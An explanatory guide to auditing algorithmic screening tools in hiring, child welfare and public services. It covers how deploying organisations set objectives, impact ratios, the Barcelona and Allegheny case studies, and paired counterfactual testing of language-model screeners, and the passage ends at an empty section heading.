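# Auditing algorithmic screening tools when the deploying organisation sets the objective

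## What screening tools do and who sets their objectives

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters cases so that people review only some of them. Employers use such tools on job applications, hospitals on patient records, and public agencies on benefit claims, usually because of the number of cases. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) put the average job posting at more than 100 candidates. An audit of a screening tool is a structured examination of which cases the tool selects and which it leaves out.

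The organisation that uses a screening tool often decides what the tool selects for, so two employers who buy the same product can select quite different people with it. Much of the argument about these tools concerns the software and the company that built it, but an auditor who wants to judge a tool also has to find out what someone set it up to do.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. She uploads a CV and fills in a short questionnaire. The software extracts job titles, dates and licences from the CV and combines them with her answers to form the input. A filter may then reject her, whatever else her application contains, if the employer requires a driver's licence and she ticked "no". Otherwise the tool computes a score, say 62 out of 100. The employer has set a cut-off of 70, so the tool does not pass her application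 on and nobody reads it. Applicants who score 70 or more form the shortlist, and a recruiter reads their applications and decides whom to interview. If 400 people apply and 40 reach the cut-off, even a careful recruiter considers only a tenth of the applicants.

The steps vary between real tools. Fabris and colleagues describe games that measure soft skills, recorded video interviews that a model scores, and chatbots that ask job seekers basic screening questions. The output can also take forms other than a number. New York City regulates automated hiring tools under its Local Law 144, and the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists some of these forms: a tag that sorts a résumé by its key words, a recommendation to interview, and a ranking of applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description.

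Health care and public services follow much the same sequence. A hospital's tool scores patients for an extra-care programme, and nurses phone those above the cut-off. A benefits agency's tool scores claims for signs of fraud, and investigators open the highest-scoring files. Unlike the extra-care programme, a fraud investigation burdens the people selected, so an auditor has to establish early whether the harm comes from being selected or from being passed over.

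### Who can see what

The vendor builds and supplies the tool. It has the source code and the model, and often data from many customers, but it may never learn how the people it scored turned out. The deploying organisation is the employer, hospital or agency that uses the tool on its own cases. It knows its own settings and can follow the people it took on, but it may have little idea how the model reaches a score. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, which shortlists candidates through another company's platform,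 reports this gap in knowledge between vendor and customer among its findings.

The reviewer is the recruiter, nurse or investigator who reads what the tool passes on. A reviewer can notice a weak candidate on the shortlist but cannot see a strong candidate whom the tool removed.

Auditors can examine only what they are given access to. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two reviews of hiring vendors, both called audits. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA, which examined the documentation of one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models itself. Researchers from Northeastern University, working with Pymetrics, received documentation, data and source code, and examined seven models, some drawn at random from recent clients. Other auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and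 see outputs. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig point out in *Why do we need to be bots?* that such testing can reveal undesired behaviour but does not examine how the system was configured.

Vendors and employers have separate roles, but their responsibility can overlap. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, reports that the court in a US age-discrimination case against the vendor Workday extended liability to the company as an "agent" of the employers who were its customers.

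### Where the organisation sets the objective

The objective is what the tool's setup makes it select for. An organisation may never write it down in a sentence. It sets the objective through practical choices, many of which look like administration:

- The target variable is the measured outcome that a predictive tool learns to predict. A hospital looking for patients who need extra care may choose next year's medical bills, because it already has the billing data. The tool then finds expensive patients, who are not always the sickest.
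- Training examples show the tool what a good case looks like. Fabris and colleagues describe game-based assessments that look for similarity to desirable candidates such as current employees. If most current employees came from two universities, the habits of those graduates become part of the objective.
- Filters and keywords remove or promote cases outright. An employer that filters out gaps in employment will lose parents who stopped work to raise children, whatever it meant the filter to catch.
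- Weights settle what counts for more. A housing office might give 30 points for years on the waiting list and 10 for overcrowding, or the reverse. Where the tool is a language model, a written prompt does this job: "prefer people who have worked in small companies".
- The cut-off decides how many cases a person will see. A benefits agency whose investigators can handle 200 files a month may place it wherever 200 claims score above it, in which case the threshold for suspicion depends on the staffing budget.

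Vendors supply defaults for many of these settings, and a busy customer may accept them all. Accepting the defaults still sets an objective, though possibly one that nobody at the organisation considered.

The same screening tool can work very differently depending on the objective each organisation chooses. In an invented example, a bank and a travel company license the same assessment for their call centres. The bank loses half its new staff within a year, so it has the tool predict who will stay for twelve months. The travel company wants sales, so it chooses weekly bookings as its target variable. The same four people apply to both companies.

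| Applicant | Work history | Bank: chance of staying a year | Travel company: predicted bookings per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | One job in nine years | 85% | 11 |
| Ben | Two jobs in ten years | 75% | 13 |
| Chloe | Five sales jobs in six years | 40% | 24 |
| Dev | Three sales jobs in four years | 45% | 21 |

Each company shortlists its top two candidates, so the bank's recruiter reads about Ana and Ben, and the travel company's recruiter reads about Chloe and Dev. The vendor's source code is identical at both companies, and the vendor could honestly describe both versions as predicting success in the role. Inferring the objective from a shortlist is harder than it looks from this table, because several objectives can produce the same shortlist.

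### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The commonest audit measure compares groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its cases that the tool passes on. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In a worked example in the New York rule, an employer's tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

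impact ratio = (170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.436 ÷ 0.517 = 0.84

The ratio of 0.84 passes a US rule of thumb from 1978. Under its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one as no such evidence. However, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as evidence if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and one below 0.8 may not if the numbers are very small. In the New York example, the numbers are very small for Native American women. The tool selects 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men, the most-selected group in that comparison. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90.

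Some features of these rules matter when the deploying organisation controls the settings. For tools that give scores, New York calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top 5% uses a much higher cut-off, and the share of each group above it may be quite different. Under the "bottom line" provision of the federal guidelines, the agencies will not usually examine the separate parts of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact overall, so a screen that favours one group can escape attention when later interviews even out the totals.

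Pooling data can also hide disparities. New York lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, provided that it contributes its own data if it has used the tool. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at the bank, a ratio of 0.6, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at the travel company. The pooled data show 80 of 200 advancing in each group, a ratio of 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines Pymetrics recommendations across many employers, argues for analysing each position separately, and this example supports that approach.

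The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the guidelines that contain it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC then listed the guidelines for withdrawal, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change the statute, so employers would still be liable for neutral-looking practices that shut out one group more than another without a job-related reason. Auditors will probably keep calculating the ratio, but it only compares how often each group gets through, so a tool that drew names at random would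 score close to 1.0 on a large enough sample.

### Where algorithm audits come from

The audit method predates screening software. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace it to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development tested landlords for racial discrimination. In the correspondence study, the version best known from hiring, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the name. This is harder in studies that send actors in person, because two people always differ in more than one respect.

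Around 2010, researchers began applying the method to software. An early example, cited in Penn HCI's course slides *AI Auditing*, is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of advertising on Google. She found that a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up an ad hinting that the person had been arrested.

Sandvig and colleagues named five designs for auditing online platforms. In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm itself. A noninvasive user audit collects what ordinary users report or agree to share. In a scraping audit, a program sends repeated queries and records the results, without posing as a user. In a sock puppet audit, researchers pose as users through accounts they control. A crowdsourced audit uses recruited people instead of those accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems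 in social media platforms* (2021) adds a sixth, the API audit, in which the auditor collects data through an interface the platform provides for other programs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends code audits for finding out what a system optimises. Sandvig and colleagues expected less of them, because no one writes a line of code that says to reject a racial group, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the algorithm runs on particular data. For a screening tool, their doubt carries more weight, at least where the auditor gets the vendor's code without the customer's configuration, since the bank and the travel company run the same code.

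American Airlines set the objective for SABRE, a reservation system it ran that travel agents used to book flights on most airlines. Its staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they chose sorting criteria, such as nonstop service, that matched the airline's own flights. Each criterion looked reasonable, but the company's president then told Congress that favouring its own flights was the point of building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to give anyone who asked their current sorting criteria and the weight of each. Most auditors of hiring tools can't expect that much disclosure.

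### Why a rejected applicant sees so little

Methods from platform research need adapting for screening tools, because most of them were developed for recommenders, systems such as news feeds that choose and order content for a user. Users see a recommender's output repeatedly. Krafft and colleagues began their study after followers of a German television station complained that Facebook showed them mostly the station's crime stories; they had seen enough of their feeds to suspect a pattern. The researchers set up 30 accounts that followed only the station, logged in daily and saved the posts. After three days, no two accounts had the same selection. Facebook started banning the accounts on the fourth day and had banned them all by the end of the tenth. This cut the study short, but the researchers still had repeated observations of the same accounts.

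A rejected applicant usually receives a single refusal or no reply. She cannot repeat the screening to see whether the result changes, and she does not know who else applied or what they scored. She has only her own data, but Brookings notes that proving algorithmic discrimination in court would often require hiring data on many candidates.

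## Finding out what the organisation asked the tool to select

An audit of a screening tool starts with reading documents and interviewing people, before any test applications or selection-rate calculations. The auditor reconstructs the objective first because the same result can call for different remedies depending on its cause. If a tool rejects applicants with gaps in their employment, the employer may have ticked a box that does this, or a model may have learned the pattern from past hiring decisions. The employer can untick a box in a minute, but changing the model requires new training data and probably a negotiation with the vendor.

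### The order of work

The auditor first maps every stage between a case's arrival and someone acting on it. Manuals help, but watching a member of staff take a recent case through the system is better, because people work around steps that the manual describes. The map should also cover what people do with the output. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. In an office like that, a new setting that moves families from 9 to 11 on a 20-point scale may have no effect, while a change near the top could matter a good deal.

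The auditor writes down who controls each stage. Two parties often share control of a stage. For example, an employer may pick the keywords, while the vendor's software determines whether a search for "nurse" also finds "nursing assistant".

Then the auditor collects the settings that fix the objective, from the target variable to the cut-off, and the dates that any training examples cover. The auditor should ask for each one as it exists in the system (a database query, a screenshot of the filter page, the full text of a prompt), because sales material and web pages tend to paraphrase. The auditor also needs each setting's change history. Suppose the warehouse employer with the cut-off of 70 had used 60 until March. An applicant who scored 65 in February would have reached a recruiter, but an identical applicant in April would not, so an analysis that pools the whole year would not accurately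 describe the tool under either cut-off.

Finally, the auditor notes what information is missing and why. If someone has it but will not release it, a contract or a legal right of access may help. If nobody recorded it, the auditor can only recommend logging it from now on and treat what staff remember as weaker evidence.

### A job-matching service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send each employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* follows this whole process, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy and shows how far the candidate got. The auditors divided the process into seven stages.

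| Stage | Who controls it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | Any set procedure for checking the requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Barcelona Activa | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | All records of the keywords |
| 4. Platform runs the search | Analyst and TalentClue | The matching logic, its weights, and records of which filters analysts used |
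| 5. Platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Any record of who was left out |
| 6. Analyst draws up the shortlist | Analyst | Written criteria, and reasons for leaving people out |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on what happened next |

The most serious gaps are in the fourth stage. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates directly by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not disclose whether its search matches keywords exactly, loosely or by meaning, or whether it had ever tested the results for fairness.

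The agency therefore had no single objective to give an auditor. The objective for each vacancy was in effect the search an analyst built from the employer's requirements, and no record of that search survived.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. The ratio may be unreliable because it depends on records marked "hired" at an agency that does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The auditors found larger gaps in shortlisting when they separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

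| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time roles fall below four-fifths. The drop is sharper in some sectors, such as real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

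The records include nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Biased searching alone would probably have left at least a few older people among the registered candidates. The auditors acknowledge that the agency may have failed to reach them, or that a cleaning rule may have removed them from the data. Some figures for small groups also need checking. The paper reports that analysts forwarded to employers 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU, which would be less than a fifth of one person.

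The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, from about 18% to about 9%, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if the ratio between men's and women's rates had stayed the same. Rough impact ratios still improved, from about 0.7 to about 0.87. There is no change history for the keywords, the filters or the platform, so nobody can say what caused the improvement.

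The data also do not show how far the platform and the analysts were each responsible for a result. Suppose an employer wants a full-time site manager, and the shortlist of ten includes one woman. The analyst may have typed *jefe de obra*, the masculine form of the job title, and a platform that matches words exactly would then miss a woman who wrote *jefa de obra*. A platform that matches by meaning would find her but might rank her low. The analyst may also have switched on the sex filter, or read her profile and decided not to shortlist her. Or perhaps few women with the right experience had registered. An auditor cannot distinguish these explanations using only the surviving records.

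The auditors also could not compare equally qualified men and women, because the data don't include qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of the records lack the candidate's gender. *Applied and Filtered* argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, since analysts do the matching. That conclusion seems too strong without data on experience or on the hours people wanted, and the paper's limitations section is more cautious.

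Better logs would have narrowed the possibilities. If the agency had kept each search, the profiles it returned and the final shortlist, an auditor could have examined the search by comparing the registered candidates with the returned profiles. The auditor could then have examined the analyst's choices by comparing the returned profiles with the shortlist. Rerunning a saved search with *jefa* in place of *jefe* would have shown how much the results depended on the wording.

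### A child-neglect hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has documented its choices far more fully. Since August 2016, its child-welfare hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. A call screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool, which uses county data to produce a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, so the score does not affect whether those reports are investigated.

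*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the first version predicted two outcomes. One model estimated whether the child would enter out-of-home care within two years. The other estimated whether a child whose report the county had not investigated would be reported again in that time. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

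The developers later dropped the model for repeat reports and recorded their reasons. Repeated calls can come from a custody dispute. Black children are more over-represented among reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports will tend to score them higher. Staff found the repeat-report model's high-scoring cases less convincing, and a comparison with hospital records of injuries suggested that it added nothing to the first model.

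The county also changed the rules that turn a score into a default decision.

| | First version, 2016–2018 | April 2019 | April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome predicted | Placement in care, or a repeat report | Court-ordered placement | Court-ordered removal |
| Default is to investigate | Score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 |
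| Default is not to investigate | None | Score of 10 or less, all children 12 or older | Score of 12 or less, all children 7 or older |

Both changes to the bottom row enlarge the group of families the county leaves alone by default, and neither involves the model. The 2019 report gives the upper age limit as "16 years or younger" in the definition but as under 16 in the message screeners see. An auditor would have to check the running system to find out how the county treated a household whose youngest child was 16.

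Supervisors can override the defaults, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) notes that in an early period they overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. The tool also did not always run as the county had specified. In the first year a glitch showed screeners some wrong scores, although their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones on the screen. Interviewing screeners would not have uncovered the settings. Researchers found that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and that some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

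Critics object first that court-ordered removal is an action by the authorities, which may depend on how closely they watch a family as well as on what happens to the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who built the tool, call this a valid concern. They tested the tool against hospital records and found that the odds of treatment for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk reports as for others. They then ran the same comparison for cancer, which the score should not predict, and found no statistically significant link for all children together. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of cancer treatment were significantly higher in the high-risk group, at 1.68 times those of the others, so the score may partly reflect how often families use the hospital. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises a broader complaint from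 research on several such tools, that using maltreatment risk as the target directs attention to a family's deficits and away from its strengths.

Other objections concern how the county combines scores and which data it uses. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the model using data and weights obtained from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* gives the example of a family reported to the county over a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18, and the eldest's 18 puts the whole family in the high-risk group. Under this rule, 33% of Black households would have counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and household size did not explain the difference. The developers had optimised the model for AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed scores higher than one whom no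 court removed. When the ACLU retrained the model without juvenile probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The records added almost nothing to accuracy, so including them was a policy choice.

An Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2022) described Carnegie Mellon research which found that the tool, in its early years, had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. In *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, Ho and Burke (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, because versions of it had used data on mental-health diagnoses and disability benefits. The county replied that such data help to predict a child's removal from home, that parents with disabilities may need more support, and that it had sometimes taken these variables out.

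The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) also defended the tool on grounds of accuracy, agreeing in its response to an ethics review that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate measure of risk. That argument doesn't settle which outcome the tool should measure. The county's evidence on race is stronger. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom developed the tool, found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children in screening decisions by 3.3 percentage points, and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months. This is consistent with the ACLU's analysis, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with screeners' earlier judgement, while the ACLU compared it with other ways of setting it up.

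The county still uses the tool, but its public descriptions of the score do not match the technical reports. One web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another county page with the same title refers to future involvement in child welfare. The model predicts court-ordered removal, because that is the outcome it was trained on. These three outcomes differ, since a child can suffer harm that nobody reports, and a family can be involved with the agency for years without a removal.

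### How target variables get chosen

Few organisations can directly measure what they care about, such as children's safety for a county or the quality of an employee for an employer, so somebody has to choose a measurable stand-in. According to research reviewed in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026), teams usually start with an outcome that fits their goal, run into missing data or poor predictions, and switch to something else. Building and testing a model takes so long that they often try only one or a few candidates. They can therefore end up choosing a stand-in because the data is convenient, as when developers of an algorithm to identify patients with complex health needs had it predict future cost.

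Guo and colleagues also tested whether faster tools improve the choice of target. They recruited 48 people from science and technology courses, all with some training in machine learning, and gave them survey data on students during the Covid pandemic. The participants had to choose a target that would identify students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered. They could use any of ten survey answers, alone or in pairs, which made 55 possible targets. The software trained a model on each target they tried and immediately showed its sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model found.

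Some participants chose freely, and others saw recommendations ranked by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by both. Those who chose freely began with highly relevant targets but drifted towards ones that the model could predict well. They and the participants who saw only sensitivity rankings ended up with more predictable but less relevant targets than the participants who saw relevance scores. The software estimated relevance with a language model, but the pattern held when the researchers used participants' own judgements instead. The participants were students in a session of about an hour, so the size of the effect at a vendor is unknown. Coding assistants now let any team try dozens of targets in an afternoon, and the experiment suggests that this speed could make the problem worse unless somebody also checks that the targets fit the goal.

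A less relevant target is sometimes the sensible choice. Doctors would like a warning of sepsis twelve hours ahead, but a model that gives a reliable warning at three or six hours may help more patients. The auditor needs a list of the outcomes the team considered and its reasons for rejecting the others. If the only recorded reason is that the chosen target gave the best accuracy, the auditor has no evidence that anyone asked whether predicting it would serve the tool's purpose.

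### When the objective is a written instruction

A language model can screen applications without a target variable. The employer writes an instruction, the software sends it to the model with each application, and the model returns a score or a recommendation. The instruction replaces the target variable, the weights and sometimes the filters.

Suppose the warehouse company writes: "Score each applicant from 0 to 100. We want reliable people who will suit a young, fast-moving team." The company has supplied no data on which past employees proved reliable, so the score depends on associations the model learned from its training text. This may produce results the recruiter didn't intend. The model may treat long spells in one job as a sign of reliability and mark down applicants who moved often. It may also mark down an applicant whose first job dates from 1989 because of the word "young",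 even though the word describes the team.

An auditor should ask for everything the model receives. That includes any hidden instructions the vendor adds, the job description, sample applications, and the application text as the software extracts it, since the software may cut off the last page of a long CV. The vendor might instruct the model to ignore age while the employer asks it for recent graduates. The record should also include the model's name and version and any setting that controls randomness, because the same input can produce different scores after an update. Anyone with access can rewrite an instruction in seconds, and if the software keeps only the latest version, nobody can reconstruct in June why it rejected someone in April.

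Instructions are easy to read, but it is hard to check whether a model's selections satisfy them. An employer can compare a prediction of twelve months' tenure with its payroll, but "suits the team" has no recorded outcome until somebody defines one. The auditor can ask whoever wrote the instruction what they meant and what evidence would show that the model got it wrong, and file the answer with the text. Even a clear instruction shows only what the employer asked for, so the auditor still has to test whether a model told to ignore age does so.

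### The objective record

An auditor fills in a copy of the one-page record below for each period in which the settings stayed the same, and marks every entry as documented, stated by staff, inferred, withheld or never recorded. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes the Allegheny tool in a similar way, by what it infers, the data its developers used and the task it supports. The record includes the task because a family may dread an investigation but welcome the early help offered through Hello Baby, another predictive model that Allegheny County runs.

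| Entry | What to write down | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool and period | Product, version, vendor, deploying organisation, dates of these settings | Contract, release notes |
| Stated purpose | The organisation's own words, and who gave them | Procurement papers, interviews |
| Stages | Each step from arrival to action, and who controls it | Walk-through of a recent case |
| Target variable or instruction | Exact definition with its time window, or the full prompt | Training code, data query, prompt history |
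| Rejected alternatives | Other outcomes the team considered, and why it dropped them | Design notes, minutes |
| Training examples | Whose cases, from which years, and who is absent | Data documentation |
| Filters and keywords | Each rule as worded, and how the software matches it | Settings pages, search logs |
| Weights and combination | What counts for more, and how several scores become one | Model file, vendor's documentation |
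| Cut-off and defaults | The value, the share of cases on each side, who can override it and how often they do | Settings pages, override logs |
| Action | What happens to the cases above and below the cut-off | Staff procedures, interviews |
| Change history | Date, author and reason for each change | Version logs, emails |
| Gaps | What nobody recorded, and what somebody refused to release | The auditor's requests and the replies |

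## Counterfactual tests with paired applications

An employer can tell a model to ignore age, and an auditor can check whether it does by submitting the same application twice with different ages. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one attribute of an input, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. It needs only black-box access and works like a correspondence study, with a screening tool in place of the employer. Each test application is independent of the others, whereas auditing a platform that responds to a user's past behaviour requires accounts that build up a history.

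### Building the pairs

An auditor can use the objective record to choose which attributes to test. If the warehouse company asked for people who suit "a young, fast-moving team", its auditor should probably start with age. The auditor can also test attributes that the law does not protect. For example, a pair of applications that differ only in a fourteen-month break between jobs shows whether the tool penalises career breaks, and the auditor can then find out which applicants tend to have them.

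The auditor next chooses how to signal group membership. A graduation date can convey age, but few CVs state race, so auditors mostly signal it with names. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it belong to one race. Adding surnames gave them about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. An auditor who uses only one or two names per group cannot tell a reaction to "Lakisha" from a reaction to Black-sounding names in general. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how names affect résumé summaries, uses 40 first names for each of eight groups.

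An audit's result can depend on which signal it uses to indicate an applicant's group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it tested rated text less favourably when it was written in African American Vernacular English, and warns that an audit based on names alone could make the same models look unbiased. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) recommends using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each one, because a pooled average would hide the differences between them.

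Holding everything else fixed is hard. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five language models estimate a salary for every one. On average, the estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. A woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical". They then repeated the test on 300 résumés with the wording held constant. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

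Mistakes can also enter during the analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five language models. In one subsample, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but the two groups had been given different applications. On applications shared by both groups, the effect was 0.01 points.

Many auditors now use a language model to write their test résumés, but the model may make a candidate look stronger or weaker when it changes the name. To prevent this, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, generate a neutral résumé first and add the signal being tested in a separate step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, in case a model favours its own style. For a simple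 change such as a name, substituting the text with a script is safer than using a language model, and the auditor can compare the two files to confirm that nothing else changed.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, include both candidates who match the job and candidates who do not. A test with only strong candidates would miss a tool that promotes weak applicants from a favoured group.

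### Order, repeats and a plan

If the tool scores applications one at a time, the auditor randomises which version goes first, so that an update to the tool during the test does not affect one version more than the other. If the tool ranks several candidates together, the auditor also needs to randomise their positions in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same ranking, although the data were not sufficient to establish that the true effect was larger.

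A language model can also give different answers to an identical request, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The auditor measures this by submitting some applications twice without changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier work on six models in which the decision changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of such repeats. If changing the name alters 9% of decisions, but 8% also change when the same application is resubmitted, the 9% is weak evidence that the name matters.

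The spread between groups' scores has to be compared with the spread that noise produces across the same number of scores. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe an error in their earlier draft, where they divided the range of six groups' scores by the difference between two identical runs. They got about 2.4 and read it as a substantial disparity. But six random draws nearly always spread further apart than two. For normally distributed noise, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so a tool with no disparity would produce a ratio of about 2.25.

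The auditor should write down the main comparison, the number of pairs and the statistical test before seeing any results. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

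A report of a null result should also state how large a disparity the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their analysis by adding artificial disparities to some rankings. It estimated a gap of half a place as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Young and Matthews presented models with cases of patients in pain and made 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations. No racial or sex difference remained significant after correction. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but for decisions to prescribe strong opioids, one of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

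### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications to the warehouse company's tool. In each pair, version A has a white-sounding name and version B has a Black-sounding one.

| | B passes | B does not pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 440 | 60 |
| A does not pass | 30 | 470 |

In 910 pairs the tool treats both versions alike. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 90 pairs in which it does not. If the name made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly. With b for the pairs in which only A passes and c for those in which only B passes, the statistic is:

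(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of at least 10 in fewer than two of every thousand tests. A common small-sample correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. It gives 9.3 here, which leads to the same conclusion.

In the same table, the tool passes 500 of the A versions and 470 of the B versions, so the impact ratio is 0.47 ÷ 0.50 = 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold.

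These results do not conflict, because McNemar's test checks whether the name changes decisions at all, while the impact ratio measures the size of the difference in selection rates. With a tenth as many pairs in the same proportions, McNemar's statistic would fall to 1, which is not significant, while the ratio would stay at 0.94. The ratio also depends on the overall pass rate. If the tool passed 10% of A versions and 7% of B versions, the gap would still be 3 percentage points, as it is here, but the ratio would be 0.70. An auditor should report the gap with its margin of error, here about 1.1 to 4.9 points, alongside McNemar's statistic and the impact ratio.

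An impact ratio from matched pairs also differs from one calculated on real applicants. The applications in each pair have the same qualifications by design, so the ratio of 0.94 measures only the effect of the name. The company's actual ratio could be much lower if, for example, its filters remove people who live far from the warehouse and Black applicants are more likely to live far away.

If about 9% of pairs disagree, as in the example, an auditor needs roughly 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and roughly 7,000 for a 1-point gap. A hundred profiles submitted ten times each carry less information than a thousand different profiles, and the analysis has to group results from the same profile or job posting.

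### The employer study behind the method

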